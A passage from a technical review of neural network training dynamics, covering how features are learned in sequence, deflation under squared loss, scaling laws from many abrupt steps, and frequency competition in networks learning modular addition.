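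Tian analyses this coupling in a model with growth order 3, in which neurons train one after another. Without Muon, each neuron learns a feature independently of the others, so many learn one that an earlier neuron has already learned. Muon reduces the updates along directions that earlier neurons have learned, which makes later neurons more likely to learn the missing features. With ten equally strong features, it takes about 29 neurons on average to learn them all without Muon. With Muon, Tian's formula gives about 15 for one choice of starting distribution. That distribution is a special heavy-tailed one, so the exact number may differ for Gaussian weights.

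*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the order of learning under gradient descent and a simplified Muon in networks without activation functions. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, each after a wait proportional to 1/s, where s is the component's singular value. The simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. If one component is 100 times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the strong one 100 times sooner, whereas the simplified Muon finishes the weak one 10 times sooner.

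Another experiment trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. On test images where pixel and digit disagreed, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The training data were identical, so this is direct evidence that the choice of optimiser can change which feature dominates. Neither optimiser was better throughout, since SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but more when it was bright.

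This dependence on the data may explain why other studies favour Muon. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), the misleading feature, such as a digit's colour, is the dominant component of the data, and Muon learns the digit's shape faster than SGD does. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports an advantage over both Adam and SGD. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) shows that, when a model stores facts of unequal frequency, gradient descent is highly sensitive to the imbalance and Muon is not. Adam can also learn the facts evenly, but may not when the vectors that represent them overlap, as expected of a method that rescales each coordinate separately. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern when some groups of handwritten digits are rare in the training data. Muon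 learned the groups more evenly than AdamW did, and uneven learning slowed gradient descent.

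## How many neurons share out the features, and in what order

The escape times so far are for one neuron with a typical starting overlap. In a network, the neuron that starts with the largest overlap with a feature escapes first. Among 1,000 neurons in 10,000 dimensions, the largest starting overlap with a given feature is about 0.032, compared with 0.01 for a typical neuron. With k = 4 and a feature of strength 1, this larger overlap cuts the escape time from 1,250 to about 120.

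| Neurons | Best starting overlap | Wait for k = 2 | Wait for k = 3 | Wait for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical) | 0.01 | 2.0 | 33 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.4 | 10 | 120 |
| 1 million | 0.048 | 1.2 | 7 | 54 |

Adding more neurons helps much less, because the largest of N initial overlaps grows only like √(2 ln N/d). A network would need about 10^23 neurons for the largest overlap to typically start at 0.1. Width therefore shortens the wait by at most a power of log N and leaves the power of d unchanged. The gain is smallest for k = 2, which is consistent with the constant factor that Arnaboldi and colleagues found.

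Width also makes the escape time more predictable. The squared overlap of a single random neuron varies by a factor of about 170 between its 10th and 90th percentiles, while the largest squared overlap among 1,000 neurons varies by a factor of only about 1.6. With k = 4, the escape time is inversely proportional to the squared overlap, so the escape time in a wide network depends mostly on the feature's strength.

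But the first neuron to escape learns only one feature. If the teacher has many, the outcome depends on what the other neurons do next.

### Many features and many small neurons

Ren and colleagues analyse this case in the most detail. Their teacher is a sum of P terms a_p·σ(v_p·x), where the target directions v_p are perpendicular and the squares of the strengths a_p add up to 1. The activation σ is even and has an information exponent k above 2, so k is at least 4. The strengths may differ by a factor that grows with the dimension. Most earlier proofs for teachers with many features either assumed equal strengths or needed resources that grow exponentially with the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest.

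The student has N neurons, and each neuron's output weight is ρ², the squared length of its weight vector. Online SGD on the squared loss trains directions and lengths together, whereas many other proofs analyse a procedure that trains the directions first and fits the output weights afterwards. The neurons start with random directions and an extremely small length d^(−C), where C is a large constant.

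If the activation is h_k, the average loss is

L = 1/2 − Σ_j Σ_p a_p·ρ_j²·m_jp^k + (1/2)·Σ_j Σ_l ρ_j²·ρ_l²·c_jl^k,

where m_jp is the overlap of neuron j with feature p and c_jl is the cosine of the angle between neurons j and l. The first double sum pulls neurons towards features. The second pushes neurons apart and also limits each neuron's own length.

The neurons start very short, so the push between them is negligible at first. Feature p turns neuron j towards itself at a speed proportional to a_p·m_jp^(k−1), and neuron l pushes neuron j away at a speed proportional to ρ_l²·c_jl^(k−1). At a random start the cosines m_jp and c_jl are of similar size, so if neuron l has length 0.001 and the feature has strength 1, the push is about a millionth of the feature's pull. Even a thousand such neurons would barely disturb one another, so each follows the single-neuron equations from the previous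 sections.

### Greedy selection and deflation

Once a neuron has aligned with a feature, its length grows quickly until ρ² equals the feature's strength. Suppose neuron l has learned feature p. It now points along v_p, so c_jl equals m_jp for every other neuron j, and ρ_l² equals a_p. The pull from feature p and the push from neuron l therefore cancel exactly at neuron j. Feature p has disappeared from the remaining error and no longer attracts other neurons.

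This is deflation, but the squared loss makes the subtraction automatic, whereas tensor power iteration needs a separate step for it. The subtraction also happens all at once, because a neuron's length hardly changes until the neuron has turned.

We can therefore predict which neuron learns which feature from the initialisation alone. For each pair of a neuron and a feature, we compute the score a_p·m_jp^(k−2). The pair with the highest score has the shortest escape time, so that neuron learns that feature first. We then cross out that neuron and feature, take the highest remaining score, and repeat. Ren and colleagues call this procedure greedy maximum selection, a term they take from *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024), which studies several vectors hidden in one noisy tensor.

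Here is an example with k = 4, three neurons and three features. The entries are the escape times of the isolated pairs.

| | Feature A (strength 1) | Feature B (strength 0.8) | Feature C (strength 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 139 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Neuron 2 | 200 | 1,563 | 1,736 |
| Neuron 3 | 1,953 | 694 | 625 |

Neuron 1 learns A at t = 139, which rules out the entries with the next two times, 199 and 200. Neuron 3 then learns C at t = 625, and neuron 2 learns B at t = 1,563. Feature B comes last although it is the second strongest, because neuron 1, the only neuron with a good start towards B, had already learned A. For the first 139 time units, neuron 2 turned mostly towards a feature that it never learned.

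Neuron 2 still escapes towards B at the time in the table, not 139 units later, because its overlap with B was growing all along and losing A does not reset it. In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) study a related model of growth order 3 or higher, in which each neuron is a product of several separately trained vectors. They prove that as the initial weights shrink to zero, the loss under gradient flow converges to the staircase that greedy selection predicts. If there are fewer neurons than features, the learned features need not be the strongest.

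Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, saw the pattern in simulations of unmodified gradient flow before it had been proved for that case. They used 50 neurons and five components, each weaker than the last by a factor of 1.2. For their proof, they had to add a small penalty on the weights and redraw all the short neurons at random partway through each stage, because otherwise the neurons' positions late in training depend on everything that happened before, which is hard to control. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, build the same pattern into a general approximation for two-layer networks, in which dormant neurons align during a plateau, one of them activates, and the active neurons then readjust.

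Fresh data may matter more for later features than for the first. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) studies gradient flow on a fixed set of noisy tensors in d dimensions, each with k indices. Finding the first hidden vector takes slightly more than d^(k−2) tensors, while the guarantee for further vectors requires about d^(k−1). Online SGD, which draws new noise at each step, needs about d^(k−2) for every vector.

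### The theorem, and what it costs

Ren and colleagues prove that online SGD follows greedy selection. The escape-time formula given earlier for their network holds for every selected feature, using the starting overlap of the neuron that greedy selection assigns to it. Around the escape time, that neuron's squared length also jumps from almost zero to about a_p. Neurons without a feature stay tiny until the network has learned the last selected feature. The loss lies between two staircase curves whose steps come at almost the same times.

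Most of the difficulty comes from the word "almost". In the table above, neuron 3 would reach C only 10% sooner than it would reach B. Among N·P scores, some are much closer than that, and noise must not change their order. The usual analysis of online SGD determines the escape time only up to a constant factor, which is far too coarse to separate such close scores. Ren and colleagues show that the relevant scores probably differ by a relative gap of order 1/(N·P·max(N, P)), and they shrink the learning rate by the square of this gap. The number of samples then grows like d^(k−1)/a_min², as for a single feature, multiplied by a power of P.

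The required dimension d also depends on the gap. If N is at least P, d must exceed P^24, which is already 10^24 for ten features. So the theorem shows that the mechanism is right in a limit, but we need simulations to tell whether it describes a network with hundreds of features.

### Why P neurons are not quite enough

The theorem requires a width of about P log P. Models without deflation give the simplest explanation for a width of this size. With the correlation loss and equal strengths, each neuron moves to its nearest feature regardless of the other neurons, so each one in effect draws a feature at random, as in the coupon collector problem. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* shows that slightly more than P ln P neurons will probably learn all P features. With 100 features, 100 neurons would miss about 37 on average, 400 would miss about two, and 1,000 would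 almost never miss any.

The squared loss needs fewer neurons because deflation redirects surplus neurons to other features. The same paper simulates two features and ten neurons, all of which start closer to the first feature than to the second. The squared loss finds the second feature, but the correlation loss never does. In principle, greedy selection needs only as many neurons as features (N = P). But the last remaining neuron must then learn the last feature, however small their initial overlap. For k = 4, this would take more than 60 times as long as is typical in at least a tenth of runs. Extra neurons avoid this problem. With about P log P neurons, Ren and colleagues can guarantee that every selected pair starts with a squared overlap of at least (log P)/d.

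Deflation matters much more when strengths differ. With 99 features of strength 1, one of strength 0.1 and k = 4, a neuron without deflation learns the weak feature only if that feature has the highest score from the start. This happens for roughly one neuron in 20 billion. Deflation removes the strong features one after another, so a few hundred neurons are enough.

A network that is too narrow for all the features learns only some of them. If the feature strengths follow a power law, it learns at least the strongest N/log N features, up to constant factors.

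### Many abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

The loss of a large neural network usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the training time, the amount of data or the number of weights. This pattern is known as a neural scaling law. Although individual features appear in sudden jumps, Ren and colleagues explain the smooth fall in loss as the sum of many such jumps at different times.

Suppose the strengths a_p are proportional to p^(−β), with β > 1/2, and every feature's neuron starts with the same overlap, which is roughly true in a wide network.

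1. The escape time is inversely proportional to strength, so the network learns feature p at time T_1·p^β, where T_1 is the time for the first feature.
2. By time t it has learned the first p = (t/T_1)^(1/β) features.
3. Each missing feature q contributes its squared strength, q^(−2β), to the loss. The sum over all q above p is about p^(1−2β)/(2β−1).
4. Substituting for p gives a loss proportional to (t/T_1)^((1−2β)/β).

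With β = 0.8, the network learns the 10th feature at about 6 times T_1, the 100th at 40 times and the 1,000th at 250 times. The loss falls as training time to the power −0.75, so each doubling of the training time removes about 40% of the remaining loss. The loss curve looks smooth because the later drops are small. Learning the 100th feature, for example, removes only about 0.6% of the remaining loss. Ren and colleagues prove this power law up to constant factors, from the time the network learns the first features until it runs out of either neurons or features to learn.

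The growth order k affects T_1, which grows like d^((k−2)/2), but does not change the exponent for the loss. When β > 1/2, the squared strengths have a finite sum, so a few strong features account for most of the loss. If β is smaller, most of the loss comes from the many weak features, and it stays high until the network has learned a sizeable fraction of all P features.

A network of width N has no neurons for some features, which keeps the loss from falling below about N^(1−2β), up to logarithms. Computation is proportional to N·t, and the best use of a fixed amount is to make N proportional to t^(1/β). A wider network runs out of training time before it can use all its neurons, while a narrower one reaches its floor early. With this choice of N, the loss scales as computation to the power (1−2β)/(1+β), which is −1/3 for β = 0.8.

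The loss falls with a different exponent in the number of samples than in training time. A single run with a fixed learning rate follows the time law, with exponent −0.75 for β = 0.8. But the learning rate has to be small enough for the weakest feature we want to learn, so with few examples it is better to aim for fewer features and take larger steps. The number of samples needed to learn feature p then grows like 1/a_p², or p^(2β), and the best loss from n samples falls as n^((1−2β)/(2β)), an exponent of −0.375 for β = 0.8. The larger steps are too noisy for the network ever to learn the weaker features, but Ren and colleagues prove that those features do not interfere with the stronger ones.

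### What the simulation supports

Ren and colleagues compared these predictions with networks of various widths in d = 2,048 dimensions, with P = 1,024 features, β = 0.8 and activation h_4. They used gradient descent on the exact average loss, so there was no sampling noise. The losses fell smoothly, roughly as a power law towards the end, and then levelled off at values that depended on width. The best loss for a given amount of computation followed a line slightly steeper than the predicted slope of −1/3.

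They attribute the difference to the finite number of features. The derivation treats the sum over missing features as infinite, but the real sum stops at 1,024. By the integral in step 3, the loss should be about 6% below the ideal power law after 10 features, about 25% below after 100, and about 65% below after 500. A curve that falls away from a straight line this way will have a steeper fitted slope.

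This is good evidence that the steps add up as expected even when P is half of d, far outside the theorem's range. But it covers only one value of β, and without sampling noise it cannot test the exponent for data.

A power law in a real network would be much weaker evidence for this mechanism because, as *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out, step-like learning of single features can add up to any decreasing loss curve. The power law comes from the assumed strengths, and if these are equal, the steps bunch together. For an equal-strength target of order 3 with complex weights and as many neurons as features, the formula of Yarotsky and colleagues implies that the fall from 80% to 20% of the initial loss takes about 24% of the time needed to halve the loss with 128 features, and 9% with a million.

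Other mechanisms give the same exponents. Ren and colleagues note that their exponent for data matches existing results for SGD on linear models, which learn no features. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds the same exponent for the lowest error that any method could achieve when the teacher's width is proportional to d. One would therefore have to follow individual features during training to detect abrupt feature learning.

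### Quadratic networks: the same law without specialised neurons

The proof by Ren and colleagues relies on k > 2 to keep the features apart. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) treats the case k = 2, with the activation z² − 1. Almost everything else about the process is different, but the time to learn a feature is still inversely proportional to its strength. The loss therefore falls as t^((1−2β)/β) again when the strengths are p^(−β) with β > 1/2.

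The random starting overlaps hardly affect the order in which features are learned. For k = 2, a feature's waiting time depends on its starting overlap only through the logarithm, so for large d the waiting time is roughly proportional to log d divided by the feature's strength, and the strongest feature is learned first.

The neurons also need not specialise, so no single neuron has to point along a feature. This is because the output of a quadratic student does not change if we rotate its neurons, replacing them with suitable mixtures of one another. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues therefore measure how much of each target direction lies in the space the neurons span together. For large d, this quantity jumps from 0 to 1 at a time specific to that feature. A student with N neurons learns the N strongest features when β > 1/2, without the logarithmic surplus that specialised neurons need.

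Since the neurons work as a group, we can't follow one pair at a time. In an example with two neurons and feature strengths 2 and 1, the alignment with the weaker feature does not rise steadily. The proof uses a matrix Riccati equation for the whole table of alignments. This equation preserves order, so if one starting point is ahead of another, in a suitable sense for matrices, it stays ahead. The proof places the real starting point between two simpler ones, from which the features evolve separately, and shows that both lead to the same curve.

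Their theorem for SGD concerns a modified procedure that keeps the neurons perpendicular to one another and fits their lengths at the end. This procedure needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, when β > 1/2. They conjecture that ordinary SGD follows the same law, and their simulation of it with 3,200 dimensions, 2,400 features and β = 1 shows a power law. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) covers the error that remains after training has minimised the loss on a finite data set.

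### Features at an angle and uneven inputs

Assuming perpendicular features is a mild restriction for k = 2, because any quadratic teacher of this kind can be rewritten with perpendicular directions. The theory then covers it as long as the new strengths meet its conditions. For k ≥ 3 there is generally no such rewriting, and the angle between features can change the outcome.

*Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* calculates when this happens if every pair of features has the same positive dot product b, all strengths are equal and the activation is h_k. Below the threshold

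b = (k−2)/(P + k − 2),

the average of all the features is an unstable resting point for a neuron, as it is in the perpendicular case. Above it, the average becomes a local minimum of the correlation loss. With k = 4 and two features, the threshold is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. With 100 features it is about 0.02, or 88.9 degrees, so a very slight common tilt is enough. In simulations with two features, neurons from ordinary starts began to end at the average just above the threshold. The paper also cites earlier work that extends convergence to the nearest feature to nearly perpendicular features. These results leave open how far deflation under the squared loss would help, since the correlation loss has none.

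The other main assumption is that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Ren and colleagues list uneven variances as an open problem for their model. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) derives scaling laws for inputs whose variances follow a power law, when k = 2 and there is a single target direction. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) studies networks with more than two layers and again obtains a smooth power law from many sharp transitions. It still assumes Gaussian inputs, fixes the hierarchy of features in advance and trains one layer at a time.

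## Trained output weights, depth and modular addition

In the models so far, growth reinforced itself because the activation had a power above 1. Multiplying trainable weights has the same effect. If the output depends on the product of two weights, the gradient with respect to each is proportional to the other, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. Networks of plain ReLU neurons can therefore have plateaus too.

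### How multiplied weights raise the growth order

Take a neuron that outputs c·(w·x)^q, and let training change the output weight c as well as w. To isolate the neuron's size, suppose that w already points along the target direction, and call its length u. While the output is small, the remaining error is close to the whole label. If the feature has strength a, gradient flow gives

dc/dt = a·u^q and du/dt = a·q·c·u^(q−1).

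It follows that u² and q·c² grow at the same rate, 2a·q·c·u^q, so their difference never changes. The start is balanced if this difference is zero, which means u = √q·c. The two weights then keep this ratio, and

dc/dt = a·q^(q/2)·c^q.

The neuron's scale s therefore grows at a rate proportional to s^q. With c fixed, u would grow at a rate proportional to u^(q−1), so training the output weight raises the growth order from q to q + 1.

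A ReLU neuron is linear on the inputs that activate it, so q = 1 and its scale grows exponentially. With z², the solution is c(t) = 1/(1/c0 − 2a·t) for a starting value c0, which diverges at t = 1/(2a·c0). As with the overlap, the formula stops being accurate shortly before then, because the neuron's output begins to fit the label.

Depth works the same way. The gradient of a product of L trained factors with respect to each factor is the product of the other L − 1. If all the factors start at the same size, their shared size s follows ds/dt = a·s^(L−1). The neuron c·(w·x)^q is a product of q + 1 factors, q of which are w·x. The table sets all constants to 1.

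| Unit | Trained factors | Growth rate of the scale | Time from s = 0.01 to s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, or two linear layers | 2 | s | 4.6 |
| Neuron with z², or three linear layers | 3 | s² | 99 |
| Neuron with z³, or four linear layers | 4 | s³ | 5,000 |

These orders describe the growth of the neuron's scale, and the overlap can grow at a different order. If the teacher and neuron both use z³ and the inputs are Gaussian, the overlap leaves the equator at order 1, as before, while the scale grows at order 4.

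Growth also depends on the relative sizes of the weights. If c starts much larger than u, c hardly changes and the growth order stays at q until u reaches a similar size. A ReLU neuron with a large output weight therefore grows at a steady speed, without a plateau. If both weights start small, an imbalance between them fades. The difference u² − q·c² stays fixed while both squares grow, so after the weights grow tenfold, the difference is only about 1% as large relative to their squares as it was at the start.

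Weights do not even have to start small to reach a plateau. Suppose we fit a matrix gh^T, where g and h are vectors of length 1, with the product yz^T of two trained vectors. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

dy/dt = g·(h·z) − |z|²·y,

and a matching equation for z. The part of y along g grows in proportion to the part of z along h, while all of y shrinks at the rate |z|². If y and z start with length 1 in random directions, almost all of each vector is irrelevant and shrinks first. The useful parts start at about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions and can grow exponentially only once the vectors have become short. The squared error therefore falls from 2 to nearly 1, stays there until about t = 4, and then falls to 0. An attention head in a transformer multiplies even more factors, since its key, query, value and output matrices must all be roughly right before the head is useful.

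### Many neurons with one common clock

Xu and Ziyin (2025), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, extend this calculation to a whole layer of power-activation neurons with trained output weights. They restrict the inputs to multiples of one fixed vector, so there is only one feature to learn. In return, they can reduce the training of a network of any width to a single equation. From a balanced start with positive weights, it implies that the scale s_i of each neuron obeys

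ds_i/dt = C(t)·s_i^q.

The factor C(t) is the same for all neurons and shrinks as the network fits the data. For q = 1, the neurons keep their starting ratios. For q = 2, the difference 1/s_i − 1/s_j stays constant throughout training, even after the neurons begin to reduce one another's error.

If two neurons start at 0.02 and 0.01, for example, this difference is 50. For q = 2, when the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one has reached 1/51, or about 0.02, so the twofold lead has grown to about fiftyfold. For q = 1, the smaller one would have reached 0.5.

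Xu and Ziyin solve the equation completely only for q = 1. In that case, the square of the learning speed is the sum of two terms, one that depends on how strongly inputs and labels correlate and another that depends on the size of the initial weights. When the second term dominates, the network is in the kernel regime, where it can fit the data with only a small relative change in its weights and self-reinforcement has little effect.

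They also trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with initial weights of different sizes. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but those with larger initial weights had lower test accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that large weights suppress feature learning, though a network this deep is very different from the solvable model.

### From one plateau to the next

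*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) connects the plateaus in a staircase-shaped loss curve to saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The point where all weights are zero is usually a saddle.

They prove that every zero-gradient point of a narrow network also gives a zero-gradient point of wider networks, for instance by setting the extra neurons' weights to zero. They also prove that under gradient flow, neurons with zero weights stay at zero if their activation is zero at zero, and identical neurons stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave for a while like a network with one neuron, then like one with two, and so on. On each plateau, it passes close to a saddle of a narrower network.

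The number of trained factors determines how the network leaves a saddle. A two-layer linear network has two factors, and its weights along feature i grow exponentially at a rate s_i, the i-th singular value of the matrix of correlations between labels and inputs. All neurons turn together towards the feature with the highest rate. If the weights start at size ε, those along the second feature have grown to about ε^(1−s_2/s_1) when those along the first reach 1, so the data determine how well the features are separated. For ε = 0.001, the weights along the second feature have then reached 0.03 if s_2 is half of s_1, but 0.5 if s_2 is 90% of s_1.

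A unit that is quadratic in its input weights has three factors, and the starting weights separate the neurons. One neuron reaches size 1 while the others are still of order ε, as in the example with q = 2. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that higher powers separate neurons at least as strongly. Xu and Ziyin's equation supports this for a single feature, since the differences between the values of 1/s_i^(q−1) stay constant when q ≥ 2.

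Simulations confirmed two predicted differences between the linear network and the linear attention network. Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, whereas adding heads to the attention network shortened the plateaus, because the best starting weights were then closer together. Making three features equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention network.

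An activation's behaviour near zero is not always enough to predict the whole course of training. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a tanh network with small weights starts training like a linear one, and its neurons' weights align. But a group of tanh neurons with proportional weights is not equivalent to a single neuron, so the network need not approach the next saddle. With z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, the steps appeared as predicted.

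### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues turn the same picture into a procedure that predicts the times and heights of the steps. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, and alternates between two stages:

1. Each dormant neuron turns so as to increase its utility, the average product of its output and the remaining error. Its length grows at a rate set by this utility, and the first neuron to reach length 1 becomes active.
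2. The active neurons then minimise the loss together, with the dormant ones left out. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utilities for the next round.

For a neuron with L trained factors and total weight length ρ, the direction turns at a speed proportional to ρ^(L−2). The length grows at a relative rate of L·ρ^(L−2) times the utility of a neuron of length 1 in that direction. Short weights slow both by the same factor, but the length may have to grow a thousandfold while the direction only has to turn by a limited angle, so the direction settles first unless the utility is nearly flat at the start.

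If the utility per unit length is a constant U, the wait is ln(1/ρ0)/(2U) for two factors and (1/ρ0 − 1)/(3U) for three, where ρ0 is the starting length. A weak feature has low utility, so its wait is long, as in the escape-time formula.

Kunin and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron multiplies a single input coordinate by two trained weights. The match is still a conjecture for wider classes of networks, though their simulations of linear networks and linear attention follow the predictions closely. They list the restriction to two layers as the main limitation, and note that real loss curves often have no visible steps.

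### ReLU neurons can align too early

In a ReLU network with small initial weights, neurons turn towards a few directions before the output changes noticeably. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove this early alignment quantitatively in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*.

For the squared loss, let g be the average of label times input over the training set, counting only examples that activate the neuron. Early in training, dw/dt = c·g and dc/dt = w·g, up to a constant factor. If the start is balanced and c is positive, the cosine m between w and g obeys

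dm/dt = |g|·(1 − m²),

while c grows at the relative rate |g|·m. The direction thus has growth order 1 and the scale has order 2. As long as the same examples activate the neuron, it takes about 2/|g| units of time to turn from m = 0.01 to m = 0.96, and c grows less than fourfold. A start at 0.001 leaves plenty of time for this before the neuron affects the output.

Because the direction has growth order 1, the neuron ends up with a blend of the examples that activate it. As the neuron turns, it may start or stop being active on some examples, which changes g, so different neurons can reach different blends. Boursier and Flammarion show that, for generic data and under some technical conditions, nearly all neurons either align with one of a few such directions or become inactive on every example. This takes time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale. The initial scale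 must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width.

Early alignment makes the network simpler, but it can stop training from fitting the data. One example has three points at x near −1, 0 and 1, with labels near 1, 0 and 1, and a constant second input that serves as a bias. Two neurons could fit these points, yet a network with small initial weights provably converges to the best straight line, however many neurons it has. The line predicts about 0.67 everywhere, so the middle point keeps a large error.

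This happens because, with these three points, only one direction attracts neurons with positive output weights, and after aligning with it they all act as a single linear neuron. The remaining errors are about +1/3, −2/3 and +1/3. A ReLU neuron is a convex function of x, so its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. A neuron with a positive output weight and its kink between the points would reduce the error, but none is left, and a neuron with a negative output weight could only increase it. In a simulation with similar data, the error remained after two million steps.

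This failure limits when the step-by-step picture applies. A network can learn a missing feature later only if some neurons can still turn towards it, and after early alignment there may be no such neurons left.

### Why waves solve modular addition

Modular addition means computing (x + y) mod p, the remainder when x + y is divided by p. With p = 23, for example, the inputs 20 and 7 give 4. The network usually receives x and y as one-hot vectors, which are lists of p numbers with a 1 at the position of the value and 0 elsewhere, and it produces a score for each possible answer j. The neuron's input weights are a list of p numbers, which we can write as a constant plus a sum of waves cos(ωx + φ), whose frequencies are the features that compete. In each wave, ω = 2πf/p, the frequency f is an integer from 1 to (p−1)/2 for odd p, and the phase φ shifts the wave.

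Waves suit this task because adding p to a number doesn't change its remainder modulo p. A wave with a whole number of cycles per p steps likewise has the same value at x and x + p. The score cos(ω(x + y − j)) is highest when j is the correct answer.

A squared activation produces this score. If x and y share the same input weights, squaring cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) gives a cross term

2cos(ωx + φ)·cos(ωy + φ) = cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y)).

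Multiplying the first part by output weights cos(ωj + ψ) gives a term ½cos(ω(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ). For this term to peak at the correct answer, the output phase ψ must be twice the input phase φ. Most of the other terms depend on φ and cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. The exceptions come from the squares of the two separate waves, which leave smaller peaks at j = 2x and j = 2y.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 23 and f = 1, the two nearest wrong answers score 0.96 when the correct one scores 1. Summing over all 11 frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 11 and every other answer −0.5, apart from the leftover peaks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured the benefit of adding frequencies in constructed networks with 128 neurons of fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60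 with two, 0.03 with four, and nearly zero with all 11.

### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

At a random start, a neuron's weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues derive how each one grows under gradient flow on all p² input pairs, with the activation z² and small initial weights. For a given frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the phase mismatch. Then, approximately,

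dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D,

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D,

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D.

(The paper's summary of these equations has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.) The product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero over the full set of pairs, so each frequency follows its own three equations. Neurons also do not affect one another while the weights are small.

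The mismatch D shrinks towards zero, and the waves grow faster as it does. The equations keep α²·β·sin D constant, so if both waves double in size, sin D falls to one eighth of its value. A mismatch of 90 degrees therefore falls to about 7 degrees after one doubling, and the phases align long before the neuron is large.

After alignment, a balanced neuron has α = √2·β, and dβ/dt = 2p·β². This is the earlier equation for c·(w·x)² with a = p. The frequencies therefore compete with growth order 3, where two orders come from the squared activation and one from the trained output weights, and the first frequency to escape wins.

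Solving the equations for waves that start with α = β = s0 gives these escape times, in units of 1/(p·s0):

| Starting mismatch | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape time | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

He et al. prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate, with probability approaching 1 as p grows. They use a comparison theorem for differential equations to show that a frequency that starts with a smaller mismatch is larger at all later times.

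At an ordinary random start, the frequencies also differ in size, and this matters more than the theorem might suggest. A frequency that starts 21% larger makes up for a mismatch of 90 degrees. With 11 frequencies of equal starting size, the two smallest mismatches are typically about 15 and 30 degrees, and those two frequencies escape at times that differ by less than 2%. If the equations held until the faster one reached size 1, the other would be at about 0.5 for s0 = 0.02 and at 0.05 for s0 = 0.001. A neuron with a single clean frequency therefore needs very small initial weights, a large difference in starting sizes, or some later process that removes the other frequencies.

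### The experiments with p = 23

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons with AdamW on all 529 input pairs. After training, each neuron's input and output weights closely followed waves of a single frequency, with the output phase twice the input phase. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies with evenly spread phases.

These networks kept 100% accuracy when the researchers replaced ReLU with z², z⁴ or |z| without retraining. With z or z³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is no better than guessing. When the phases are evenly spread, the linear half of ReLU cancels across neurons, so the network relies on the |z| half. This supports using z² to explain the finished network. It is weaker evidence for using z² to explain training, because a ReLU neuron's scale has growth order 2 and a z² neuron's scale has order 3.

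In practice, training with z² was often unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrew the rest and dominated the output. Zhang and colleagues describe this separation between neurons for three trained factors. ReLU neurons grew to similar sizes, as expected if their growth is closer to exponential.

For ReLU, the equations no longer separate by frequency. He and colleagues calculate the gradient for a neuron that contains only frequency f and find that it also pushes the neuron towards multiples of f. The push towards the r-th multiple falls roughly as 1/r². The input weights are pushed only towards odd multiples, but the output weights are also pushed towards even ones, with the push towards 2f a fifth as strong as the push towards f. In an experiment, small waves appeared at these multiples after 30,000 steps. The calculation covers a single gradient step for a neuron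 that already has only one frequency, so it explains how a ReLU neuron stays close to that frequency but not which frequency comes to dominate from a random start.

Weight decay can remove losing frequencies later in training. In another experiment, the network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. It first memorised these pairs, and reached about 70% accuracy on the test pairs only because it treats (x, y) and (y, x) alike. It failed on test pairs whose reverse was also missing from the training data. Weight decay then shrank the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the test loss dropped sharply. This kind of delayed improvement on test data is known as grokking.

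### When the frequencies have different strengths

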